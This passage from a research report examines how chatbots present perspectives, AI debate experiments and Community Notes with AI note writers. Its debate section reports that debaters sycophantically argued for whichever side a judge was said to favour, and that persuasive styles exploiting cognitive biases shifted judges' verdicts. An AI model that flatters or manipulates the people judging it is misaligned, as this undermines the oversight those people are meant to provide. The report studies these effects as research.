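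In all of these tests, people rated the broader results about as useful and relevant as the narrower ones. This weakens a common commercial argument for narrow answers, that users want exactly what they asked for. However, the tests would have missed a small drop in ratings, and each person used the tool only once, whereas someone who gets six perspectives on every question may tire of them within a week.

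These results show that broader answers change beliefs. The three tests in the table found differences between two groups' average beliefs afterwards, but Leung and Urminsky did not score anyone's beliefs for accuracy, so the term "belief updating" in the paper's title can suggest more than the results show. The broader answers made people more positive about ageing because their own questions had tended to produce negative material. On another subject, a broad answer could push the average the other way, or leave it unchanged while bringing opposing groups closer together.

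The topic also matters. Leung and Urminsky chose caffeine partly because people can easily change their minds about it, and they expect smaller effects on politically polarised questions, where people may discount evidence they dislike. The road charge probably falls in between, because few people have firm, lifelong views on congestion pricing, but many know immediately whether they would have to pay.

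People who search with a biased question do not always get a biased answer, because the facts available online may contradict what they hoped to confirm. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* reports an experiment in which online searches reduced belief in misinformation on average, even when the researchers had told people to look for confirmation. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to confirm it. However, the same searches made people feel more negatively towards South Korea and Zainichi Koreans, the ethnic Korean community in Japan, so correcting a belief can leave an attitude unchanged or even make it worse.

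### Chatbots that argue back

A broad answer places perspectives side by side. An opposing chatbot applies more pressure, because the user has to respond to it.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Each of the 83 participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The balanced version offered one argument for the person's view and one against it, the opposing version always disagreed, and the reinforcing version always agreed.

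| Chatbot | People who changed their stance | Average trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 9 of 29 (31%) | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 16 of 27 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 9 of 27 (33%) | 5.17 |

The opposing chatbot changed more minds than the balanced one. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also changed more minds than the reinforcing one, but a standard test on the numbers above finds that difference just short of statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.06). A third of the people whose chatbot agreed with everything they said still changed their stance, and even a move from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. Some of the shifts in every group were therefore probably people reconsidering on their own, not effects of the chatbot.

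The chatbot's opposition reduced trust. Three people found it pushy or rigid. Two complained that it changed its opinion, which happened because it was instructed to oppose the user and so had to switch sides when a user came to agree with it. Song and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using several chatbots, each with a fixed viewpoint. A resident could then ask a "low-paid driver" chatbot and a "ring-road resident" chatbot the same question, and neither would switch sides to keep the argument going.

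An opposing chatbot would also argue just as hard against a resident who had weighed all eight of the city's findings as against one who had read a single headline, so a high rate of changed minds doesn't clearly show success.

Users can also be asked to argue the other side. Classroom research has generally favoured having students defend a position they reject, on the theory that people find their own arguments especially convincing. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 527 Americans, on subjects such as postal voting and oil drilling. Of these, 469 argued for or against their own view with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and the other 58 wrote essays alone.

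People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), the opposite of what the theory predicted. The gap between how they felt about people who agreed with them and people who did not also shrank more (0.21). This is probably because the chatbot gave them the opposing arguments, whereas people playing devil's advocate had to invent those arguments while the chatbot repeated the case they already accepted.

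Zhu and colleagues found one possible advantage to playing devil's advocate. Participants who did this became slightly more inclined to consider other people's points of view in the two weeks after the first session. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the comparison group of essay writers had only ten people, so the result needs repeating. A collaborative discussion worked better than an adversarial debate for people arguing against their own view, but the style made no reliable difference for people defending it.

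People who defended their own view on oil drilling against the chatbot moved further on the issue than those who defended theirs in an essay. However, their support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay writers'.

### Thinking first and reading later

The timing of another perspective can matter as much as its content. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 393 people played city councillors. A company that had contaminated the water supply offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

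To measure one-sidedness, the researchers counted the valid arguments for and against the offer in each essay and took the difference:

> One-sidedness = | arguments for − arguments against |

Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late scored 3.42, compared with 4.41 for those who never had it. Both groups made just over five arguments on average. If every argument counted for one side or the other, a typical essay contained about 0.9 arguments for the less favoured side in the late-access group, compared with about 0.4 in the group without the chatbot. That is a real improvement, but the typical essay was still very one-sided.

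People who had the chatbot throughout also scored lower on one-sidedness (3.34). But they made fewer arguments, which automatically lowers the score, so Zhi and colleagues do not treat the lower score as evidence of more balanced reasoning. These participants also remembered less of the documents' content than people who worked alone.

Waiting to use the chatbot helps only when people have enough time. When they had only 10 minutes, those given late access wrote the weakest essays, scoring 1.86 on overall quality compared with 3.80 for early access. The results suggest that a resident with a free evening before the vote would do better to read the city's findings and form a view before asking the chatbot what that view has missed, while a resident with only five minutes would do better to ask straight away.

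The choice between a chatbot and a search engine seems to matter less. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) had 194 people use one or the other to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Afterwards, search users listed 2.58 new arguments on average and chatbot users 2.77. Their critical reasoning scores were almost identical, at 2.85 and 2.82 out of 4. About two-thirds of each group reported exactly the same attitude as before, and fewer than 6% switched sides.

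This result is compatible with Leung and Urminsky's, because they varied how broad the information was, whereas both tools in *Search or Chat?* generally gave a comprehensive view of the debate. *Search or Chat?* was designed to detect medium-sized differences, so it could have missed a small one. An unchanged attitude also doesn't show that the new arguments were useless, since someone can learn three good objections to school uniforms and still reasonably support uniforms.

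### How many people would press the button?

A button that gives users a broader answer reaches only those who press it, while a broad default would reach everyone. Suppose that reading the broader answer shifts a person's belief by 0.58 points, as in the chatbot experiment, and that 5% of users press the button. The average shift across all users is then 0.05 × 0.58, or about 0.03 points.

There is little evidence about real use of these features. Leung and Urminsky asked 101 people about a "Search Broadly" button, and 84% said they would be interested in using it, but the button was hypothetical and saying yes took no effort. Cheng and colleagues propose the devil's advocate button but report no trial or usage figures. The AI-Voyager study gives no figure for voluntary use either.

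*Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight headlines about climate change in random order, four reflecting mainstream views and four reflecting alternative ones, including conspiracy theories. For the first study, the researchers selected 177 Americans with either strong or weak beliefs in conspiracy theories. Everyone had to open at least four articles, so clicks would be an imperfect measure in any case.

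In *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, Dolan (2026) reports that both groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent significantly less time on the mainstream summaries than on the alternative ones. A company that counted only clicks would have missed this difference.

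The believers trusted Infobot more than the other group did and were keener to use such a tool again, although Dubey and colleagues had expected them to distrust it. A second study with 58 people had the same result. Balance can therefore attract people who avoid mainstream news. The studies measured trust and intentions, but not whether reading both sides changed anyone's view of the climate.

### False balance

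Infobot also illustrates the main objection to showing other perspectives, because it gave conspiracy theories as many headlines as mainstream climate science. Dubey told Dolan that this probably helped the chatbot's appeal but risked creating a false equivalence and legitimising misinformation.

Encouraging people to look more widely carries a similar risk. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports an experiment in which people who searched online to check false or misleading articles became 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate them as true. Searching also made people 7.2 points more likely to rate true articles correctly. Leung and Urminsky accept that where misinformation is common, broader search results will expose some users to more of it, while making it a smaller share of what others see if their searches would otherwise have found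 little else.

Supporters of broad answers can reply that an answer can include several perspectives without treating every claim equally. An answer about the road charge could state as fact that nitrogen dioxide inflames the lungs, then present several views on whether cleaner air in the centre justifies dirtier air along the ring road, since only the second question is contested. This reply works well when facts can be cleanly separated from values, but less well when the facts themselves are uncertain, for example if experts disagreed about how many drivers would switch to the bus. The answer would then have to show how much support each forecast has, which a list of pros and cons does not do.

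### Caricatured opponents

A model can also represent a position so badly that its supporters would disown it. The fairness case might appear as "some drivers dislike paying", with no mention of the 7% of a low wage. By Chong and Druckman's account, this is worse than incomplete, because a weak frame does little to offset a strong one, and readers may believe they have heard the other side's best case.

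The obvious remedy is to involve people who hold the view. Cheng and colleagues' volunteer advocates would do this directly, but a volunteer may take hours to reply, and an obscure local dispute may have no volunteers. It would be easier to let the model write the summary and ask supporters whether it represents them, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did when they measured coverage. The drivers' charity could approve a paragraph on low wages once, and the chatbot could reuse it for every resident who asked. The charity would need to check the paragraph again whenever the charge or the evidence changed.

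### Who chooses the perspectives?

Whoever decides which views appear has considerable power over a debate, and a balanced format can hide that power. Leung and Urminsky changed people's beliefs about ageing by changing a chatbot's instructions, which its users never saw. A company could do the same to millions of people. For example, it could present six perspectives on the road charge, all from motorists, and still appear to cover a range of views.

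One response is to replace the company's discretion with a rule. Cheng and colleagues describe "population-representative feeds", which match the mix of political views among a platform's users. Users could choose which population to represent and how strongly to apply the rule to their own feeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this rule, a 250-word answer about the road charge would give 75 words to the 30% of residents who want faster traffic and 25 words to the 10% who worry about the ring road.

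Allocating space by how many people hold each view is easy to check, and it stops a small, noisy group from appearing to speak for the city. But the number of people who hold a view is a poor guide to how much it matters. Pollution along the ring road may be the most serious drawback of the charge even if few residents have heard of it, and a rule based on current opinion would still give it the least space. Giving every position equal space would avoid this problem, but anyone could then gain space by splitting one position into two.

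No rule removes the choice of which perspectives to show, so the most a company can do is let people challenge it. The company could publish the list of perspectives, say where each came from and explain why it rejected others. The ring-road residents would then have a specific list and reasons to object to, even if none of them had ever used the chatbot.

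## Do debates between AI systems help people judge?

The perspectives in a balanced answer do not respond to one another, so the reader has to notice if one of them overstates its case or leaves out something important. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each looking for faults in the other's case, and a person or another model decides between them. Experiments suggest that this helps people judge whether a factual claim is true. There is much less evidence about contested questions, where a debate can also hide a frame that both sides accept.

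### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the format as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Someone who can't tell whether an expert's answer is right may still be able to tell which of two experts won an argument. The original version has four steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
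3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, so that one debater's win is the other's loss.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater replies that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that could change the judge's mind.

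The format rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater defending a false claim has to keep the whole story consistent, while its opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. An image-recognition program that saw six random pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters could not fake a pixel and the judge was a program, so the result is weak evidence about people reading arguments.

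In later experiments, researchers have usually assigned debaters the answers they defend and let the judge take part. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could ask questions and make specific requests. In earlier experiments, debates of only one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. People may learn something from any well-informed system, so this comparison shows how much the opponent adds. Researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time. Real chatbots are right about most simple facts, so consultancy is a harder test for judges than an ordinary chatbot would be.

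### Judging factual claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both formats on claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged a claim true or false, went through three rounds with one copy of GPT-4o or, in a debate, two, and then judged the claim again. In each round of a debate, both debaters spoke and the participant could question either. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after, from 448 sessions of each format.

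| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. Its final advantage over consultancy was much larger in the mainstream group (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance), but only because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate.

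The consultancy sessions show that an unopposed advocate can often mislead people. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for a false answer to someone who had started out right, and about half of these people gave up the correct answer. Consultants arguing for the truth did better, persuading people who had started out wrong in 75% of 83 sessions. The truth therefore had some advantage even when no opponent was there to defend it, but not enough to protect people from a misleading consultant.

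Rahman and colleagues also checked whether people's confidence matched their accuracy. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

> Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. People who had read a debate scored 0.231, and people who had talked to a consultant scored 0.335. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate score but better than the consultancy score.

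Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The five experiments had 507 participants in total. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

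The gain from debate looks large partly because the debate group started below 50%. People who guess twice will be right about half the time on the second guess, so some of the improvement could have happened without a debate. The two groups' final scores are nine points apart, and with roughly 100 people in each experiment, chance alone could produce that gap. The study therefore gives better evidence that people improve after a debate than that debate beats consultancy. Rahman and colleagues' larger set of judgements gives stronger support for debate over consultancy.

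Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of small groups. In a weighted vote, each answer counts in proportion to the person's stated confidence, so one person with a confidence of 90 outvotes two with 40 each. Weighted votes were correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Simple majority votes improved almost as much, from 43.1% to 62.5%. Voting helped only after people had read a debate. When people discussed the question after reading, their accuracy did not improve further (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

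A company might prefer AI judges because they are cheaper, but debate helped them less consistently. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no reliable change.

### Style and speaking order

Debate helps only if judges respond to the better argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective mystery and decide which of two suspects was guilty. Both debaters worked from the same story and could not invent facts. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as the tendency to trust longer or more technical-sounding text. That side accused the real culprit in some versions and an innocent suspect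 in others.

On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If readers would otherwise have split evenly, a side would win about 59% of the time when it used the style and about 41% when its opponent did, even though the evidence in the story was the same.

This figure may overstate the effect of ordinary persuasive writing. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side given the persuasive style and none away. None of the four styles they tested had a statistically reliable effect on its own.

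Only 30% of participants could say which side had used the style. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have helped them resist it, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

People were also more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may simply have been easier to solve.

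The opening statements are the part of this experiment closest to framing. Before making any accusation, each debater described the case using true facts that favoured its side, which is framing in Entman's sense. However, every version of a debate had the same openings, so the 8.6 points measure later differences in style and presentation. Another experiment could keep the arguments the same and vary only the facts in the openings.

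### When no answer is correct

All three experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count correct verdicts. The premise that lies are hard to defend also applies only when one side is wrong. If a debater claimed that the road charge would halve traffic, an opponent with the city's study could show that the forecast was 15%. But every sentence in the congestion answer is true, so an opponent has no lie to expose.

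The opponent can still attack an omission. A debater opposing the road charge has a reason to mention that it would take 7% of a low wage, which the congestion answer leaves out. This is probably the main benefit of debate for framing, because the reader no longer has to find the missing fact alone. The reader still has to weigh that fact against faster buses, though, and another round of argument may not settle the question. Few facts about the road charge are as decisive as the passport in the holiday example, where nobody can go to Bali without one.

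Debates can also leave out relevant considerations. Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to follow one line of argument to the point of disagreement, instead of listing every consideration. That makes sense for finding an error in a long calculation, but in a debate about the road charge, the debaters could spend six turns on whether the traffic forecast is reliable and never discuss exhaust fumes.

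In practice, AI debates seem to cover a wide range of values. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared them with human debates on 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions. They scored each argument on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, tradition and achievement. The AI debates expressed as many of these values as the human ones, and often more, but the individual speeches were less focused. The researchers measured this with entropy:

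> *H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) × log *P*(*v*)

Here *P*(*v*) is the share of a speech that appeals to value *v*. A speech entirely about security has an entropy of 0, while one split equally among four values has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. AI speeches tended to have higher entropy than human ones. A reader might therefore see many considerations but no strong case for any of them. Chong and Druckman found that weak frames do little to offset strong ones. Li and colleagues did not test how the texts affected readers' opinions.

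*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined debates on 145 subjective questions from collections of moral dilemmas and contentious issues, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers first asked each model for its view several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which its view was stable. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

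The judge usually chose the same side of a question whichever models were debating. Its verdicts on the same question agreed 84.5% of the time when the debaters spoke simultaneously and 85.9% when they took turns. The researchers suggest that the judge's own leanings explain much of this agreement. Some of it could also be because one side had the better case, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart without a correct answer.

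The debaters were also sycophantic. When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model's usual view, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side. This would be a serious problem in a debate for a resident who had already told the chatbot they supported the charge, because both debaters might argue for it if they could choose their positions. The researchers avoided this by assigning the second debater the opposite side.

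However, assigning sides does not make the contest even. Models won more often when defending the view they already favoured. Yet when a different model compared single arguments without knowing which view the model that wrote them favoured, it rated arguments against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. Debaters may have won more often with their favoured views because the judge shared their leanings and found those views easier to accept. Speaking second was an advantage with this judge, whereas people in the detective study seemed to favour whoever spoke first. Anyone running a debate for the public would have to test the speaking order with human readers.

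There is much less evidence from people. In *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), 20 people rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −10 to 10 before and after reading debates generated by GPT-4. The researchers thought that biased debates had less effect because their bias was obvious, but the sample was too small to show whether this is true.

### A debate inherits the frame of its question

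Both debaters normally accept the question they receive, so whoever writes it decides what they can usefully argue about. The table shows three debates about the same road charge, in which each debater uses the strongest relevant points from the city's study.

| Question | Case for "yes" | Case for "no" | What both sides can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the charge make journeys noticeably faster? | Traffic falls by 15% and a bus trip takes 34 minutes instead of 40 | Six minutes is too little to matter | Low wages, exhaust fumes |
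| Is the charge fair to low-paid workers? | Seven in ten already travel by bus or train | It takes 7% of a low-paid driver's wage | Exhaust fumes near the schools and along the ring road |
| Should the city introduce the €6 charge? | Faster buses and cleaner air in the centre | The cost to low-paid drivers and dirtier air along the ring road | Exempting low earners, trying a lower charge |

Both sides of the debate about journey times could be accurate, answer every objection and persuade equal numbers of readers, but they would still present the charge as a traffic issue. Their disagreement might even make this harder to notice, because a reader who has followed a fierce debate may assume that it covered everything important.

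Debating the broadest question brings in most of the city's findings, which shows that a debate can do more than a single answer if the question allows it. But the debaters still argue only for "yes" or "no". In the fictional survey described earlier, 15% of residents want the charge with an exemption for low earners and 10% want a one-year trial at a lower rate, so no debater argues for what a quarter of residents want.

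A slanted question can also affect how well the debaters argue. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reports that models' accuracy varied strongly when a question's wording leaned towards one answer. It proposes that models pick up the assumptions in a prompt, much as people look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Two copies of one model that read the same slanted question might then share a weakness that neither would expose in the other. The experiment measured factual accuracy, so it is only suggestive about questions of emphasis.

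### Letting a debater challenge the question

The original format already allows debaters more freedom than the human experiments did. Its holiday question is open, so they can propose any destination. If the question were "What should the city do about traffic in the centre?", a debater could defend an exemption for low earners or more bus services. An open question still has a frame (this one treats traffic as the problem), but it excludes fewer answers than a closed one.

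Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to reward a debater that convincingly argued that a question could not be settled. In their example, a debater might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and the opponent could reply with an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. A debater should not win just by pleading ignorance, because it could then use that tactic on every question, making the debate useless.

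A similar rule could allow challenges to the question itself:

1. Before the debate, either side may propose a different question. It must name a consideration that the original leaves out and point to evidence for it.
2. The opponent can defend the original question or argue that the replacement is more slanted.
3. The judge chooses one question, or asks the debaters to answer both.
4. The reader sees the challenge, the reply and the judge's choice alongside the debate.

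A debater could object that the question about journey times leaves out the 4% rise in nitrogen dioxide along the ring road, and propose asking whether the city's residents would be better off overall. The opponent might reply that "better off overall" is too vague to debate, and suggest asking about journey times and pollution separately. Even if the judge kept the original question, the reader would have learned about the rise in pollution.

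The three human experiments left debaters little room to challenge the question. Rahman and colleagues assigned one debater to "true" and the other to "false". Carro and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments, told debaters to keep to a line of argument that fitted their assigned side, partly to stop the two from moving towards the same position. The debaters in the detective study had to accuse one of two suspects. These rules make the results easier to interpret, but the experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether people would benefit from a challenge to the question.

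The rule also has a weakness, because a debater that is losing an argument about bus times will try to change the subject. Requiring evidence for the missing consideration would prevent the emptiest challenges, but it would not bring in a consideration that helps neither side, such as an exemption that would weaken both the case for the full charge and the case for rejecting it. A third AI system could raise such a consideration, winning only if the judge agreed that it mattered. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, designed debates among multiple AI personas to reduce confirmation bias on controversial issues, so including more than two debaters is practical.

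People affected by the issue could propose questions too. The drivers' charity might want a debate about wages, while the parents at the schools might want one about exhaust fumes. If the chatbot used both, readers could compare the debates and see how much each left out.

When a question has no correct answer, a debate could count as successful if it helped readers understand the choice better and made them less influenced by irrelevant features of the debate. Readers should be able to name the main considerations, including any that the question excluded, and describe an opposing view in a way its supporters would accept. Their verdicts should not change when the debaters swap speaking order or writing style. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers another possible standard by comparing how people's views change after talking to AI with how they change in polls where people deliberate together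 first.

Irving and colleagues suggested choosing a subject on which people tend to give biased answers without help, then checking whether more rounds of debate reduce the bias. For the road charge, researchers could randomly assign residents to see a question about either a "clean-air charge" or a "driving tax", and then to read either a single answer or a debate. If debate reduced the influence of the wording, the gap in opinion between the two wordings would be smaller among residents who read a debate than among those who read a single answer. The researchers would also need to ask residents what they thought was missing, since the gap could close just because every debate had ignored the ring road.

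## Could readers attach notes to AI answers?

A debate between AI systems helps only the people who read it. On X (formerly Twitter), a feature called Community Notes lets readers attach notes to posts. Everyone who later opens the post sees the note, but only if people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. Researchers call this selection rule "bridging".

A similar feature for AI answers would let third parties post objections where other readers could see them. It would suit answers that reach many people and complaints that name a specific omission. It would be less useful for disputes over which consideration deserves most emphasis, because an objection that appeals to only one side would not be shown.

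### From a draft to a displayed note

Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*, recall that the pilot began in January 2021 with 500 people. Notes appeared on a separate site, and a note counted as valid if 84% of its raters found it helpful. X now shows notes beneath posts to all its users, and a bridging algorithm has replaced the 84% rule. The process has four steps:

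1. A contributor writes a short note, usually with links to sources, and classifies the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". The reasons on offer include factual errors and missing context.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
3. The algorithm scores the note. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before it can count as helpful, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.
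4. If the score is high enough, the note appears beneath the post. Later ratings can still remove it.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) checked X's published code and found that only notes calling a post misleading can appear. If the same rule applied to AI answers, readers could see accepted notes that call an answer misleading, but not accepted notes that defend it.

The designers also had to decide how to frame the notes. An early mock-up put them in an orange box headed "This is misleading information". The team later settled on "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". That wording suits complaints about framing, because readers can add a missing consideration without accusing anyone of a falsehood.

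Meta, TikTok and YouTube have launched their own versions of X's Community Notes. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three companies started from X's algorithm, but that none publishes its code or data as X does.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula:

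> Predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the overall average rating.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, meaning how much more generously than average this person rates notes.
- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness, the score that decides whether it appears.
- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. The product is positive if the note appeals to people with that viewpoint and negative if it puts them off.

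The algorithm picks the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. It infers each rater's viewpoint, a single number, from their earlier ratings and not from any political label someone has entered, so two people who keep disagreeing about notes get numbers that are far apart. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, report that the threshold for displaying a note is typically 0.40.

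Suppose someone posts on X that the road charge will clean up the city's air, and two people write notes on the post. One note reads "This charge punishes working people who have no choice but to drive." The other reads "The city's study also forecasts 4% more nitrogen dioxide along the ring road." A hundred people rate each note. Let μ be 0.3 and every rater's leniency be 0, with a viewpoint of +0.5 for opponents of the charge and −0.5 for supporters. All these numbers are invented.

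| | "Punishes working people" | Ring-road pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents who rate it helpful | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Supporters who rate it helpful | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

For the first note, the formula has to predict 1 for opponents and 0 for supporters:

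> 0.3 + *i*ₙ + 0.5 × *f*ₙ = 1
>
> 0.3 + *i*ₙ − 0.5 × *f*ₙ = 0

Adding the two lines gives *i*ₙ = 0.20, and subtracting them gives *f*ₙ = 1. The viewpoint term accounts for the opponents' high ratings, so the note's own score is low. If another 900 opponents rated the note helpful, the two equations would stay the same. The second note has an average rating of 0.8 on both sides, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.50. The second note is displayed, although a smaller share of its raters liked it than liked the first.

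The example leaves out the penalty for large values, which would change both scores somewhat. X's full system also checks for groups of accounts that rate together, and it holds back some provisionally helpful notes while it gathers more ratings.

### How often notes appear, and how soon

Most notes never appear. Selvam and colleagues found that of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% were rated helpful, 4.0% were rated not helpful, and 88.1% had the status "needs more ratings".

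Notes can have that status for two reasons. Many have attracted too few raters. Others have plenty of ratings, but a filter blocks them because their support comes mostly from one side, as the American think tank R Street explains in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). A framing complaint that divides readers would usually end up in the second group.

Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check in early 2026. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of the posts, and 3.3% displayed one. Many posts did not need a correction, since Grok judged about half of those it ruled on to be true. But even among those it judged false, only 7.0% displayed a note.

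Notes also arrive much more slowly than chatbot answers. Grok typically replied within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median wait of 17.6 hours before a health-related note received a helpfulness status. With a wait that long, someone who consults a chatbot the evening before a vote would vote before the note appeared.

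A note can greatly reduce sharing once it appears. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached. They also cite Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete them. Neither result shows that readers understood the issue better. Sharing also matters less for a chatbot's answer, which people mostly read alone.

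### When AI systems write the notes

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes but left the rating to people. R Street examined 423,915 notes from the following seven months. AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. On political subjects, it displayed 15.8% of the AI notes and 5.7% of the human ones.

These figures do not prove that AI systems write better notes, because the systems can also choose easier posts. X's own AI system, the Community Writer, predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note and skips many of the others. R Street also reports that, among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. But that calculation leaves out every note that the filter for one-sided support blocked, so it reveals little about divisive subjects.

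AI systems now write most of the notes that people see. In May 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of visible notes. By June, according to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer alone had written 52%. Its notes took up only 22% of all ratings, partly because it deletes them when early ratings are poor. Human raters still catch some mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found that raters had kept a bot's note from appearing when it did not seem to reflect that Donald Trump was serving a second term as president.

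It is less certain that enough people would keep writing and rating notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok arrived on X to project how participation would have developed without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. The researchers had no version of X without Grok for comparison, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the shortfall.

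R Street found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025, so AI writers did not visibly displace them in that period. But *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that human contributions are far below their earlier peaks. If people turn to a chatbot instead of writing and rating notes, fewer will be available to check its answers.

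### Finding something to attach a note to

Most chatbot answers have one reader, so a note on such an answer could never collect ten ratings. Each note that appears requires far more than ten ratings in total, because raters also rate notes that never appear. R Street calculated that X's raters supplied 304 ratings for every AI-written note that appeared, and 908 for every human-written one. Notes on AI answers therefore need to be attached to something that many people see.

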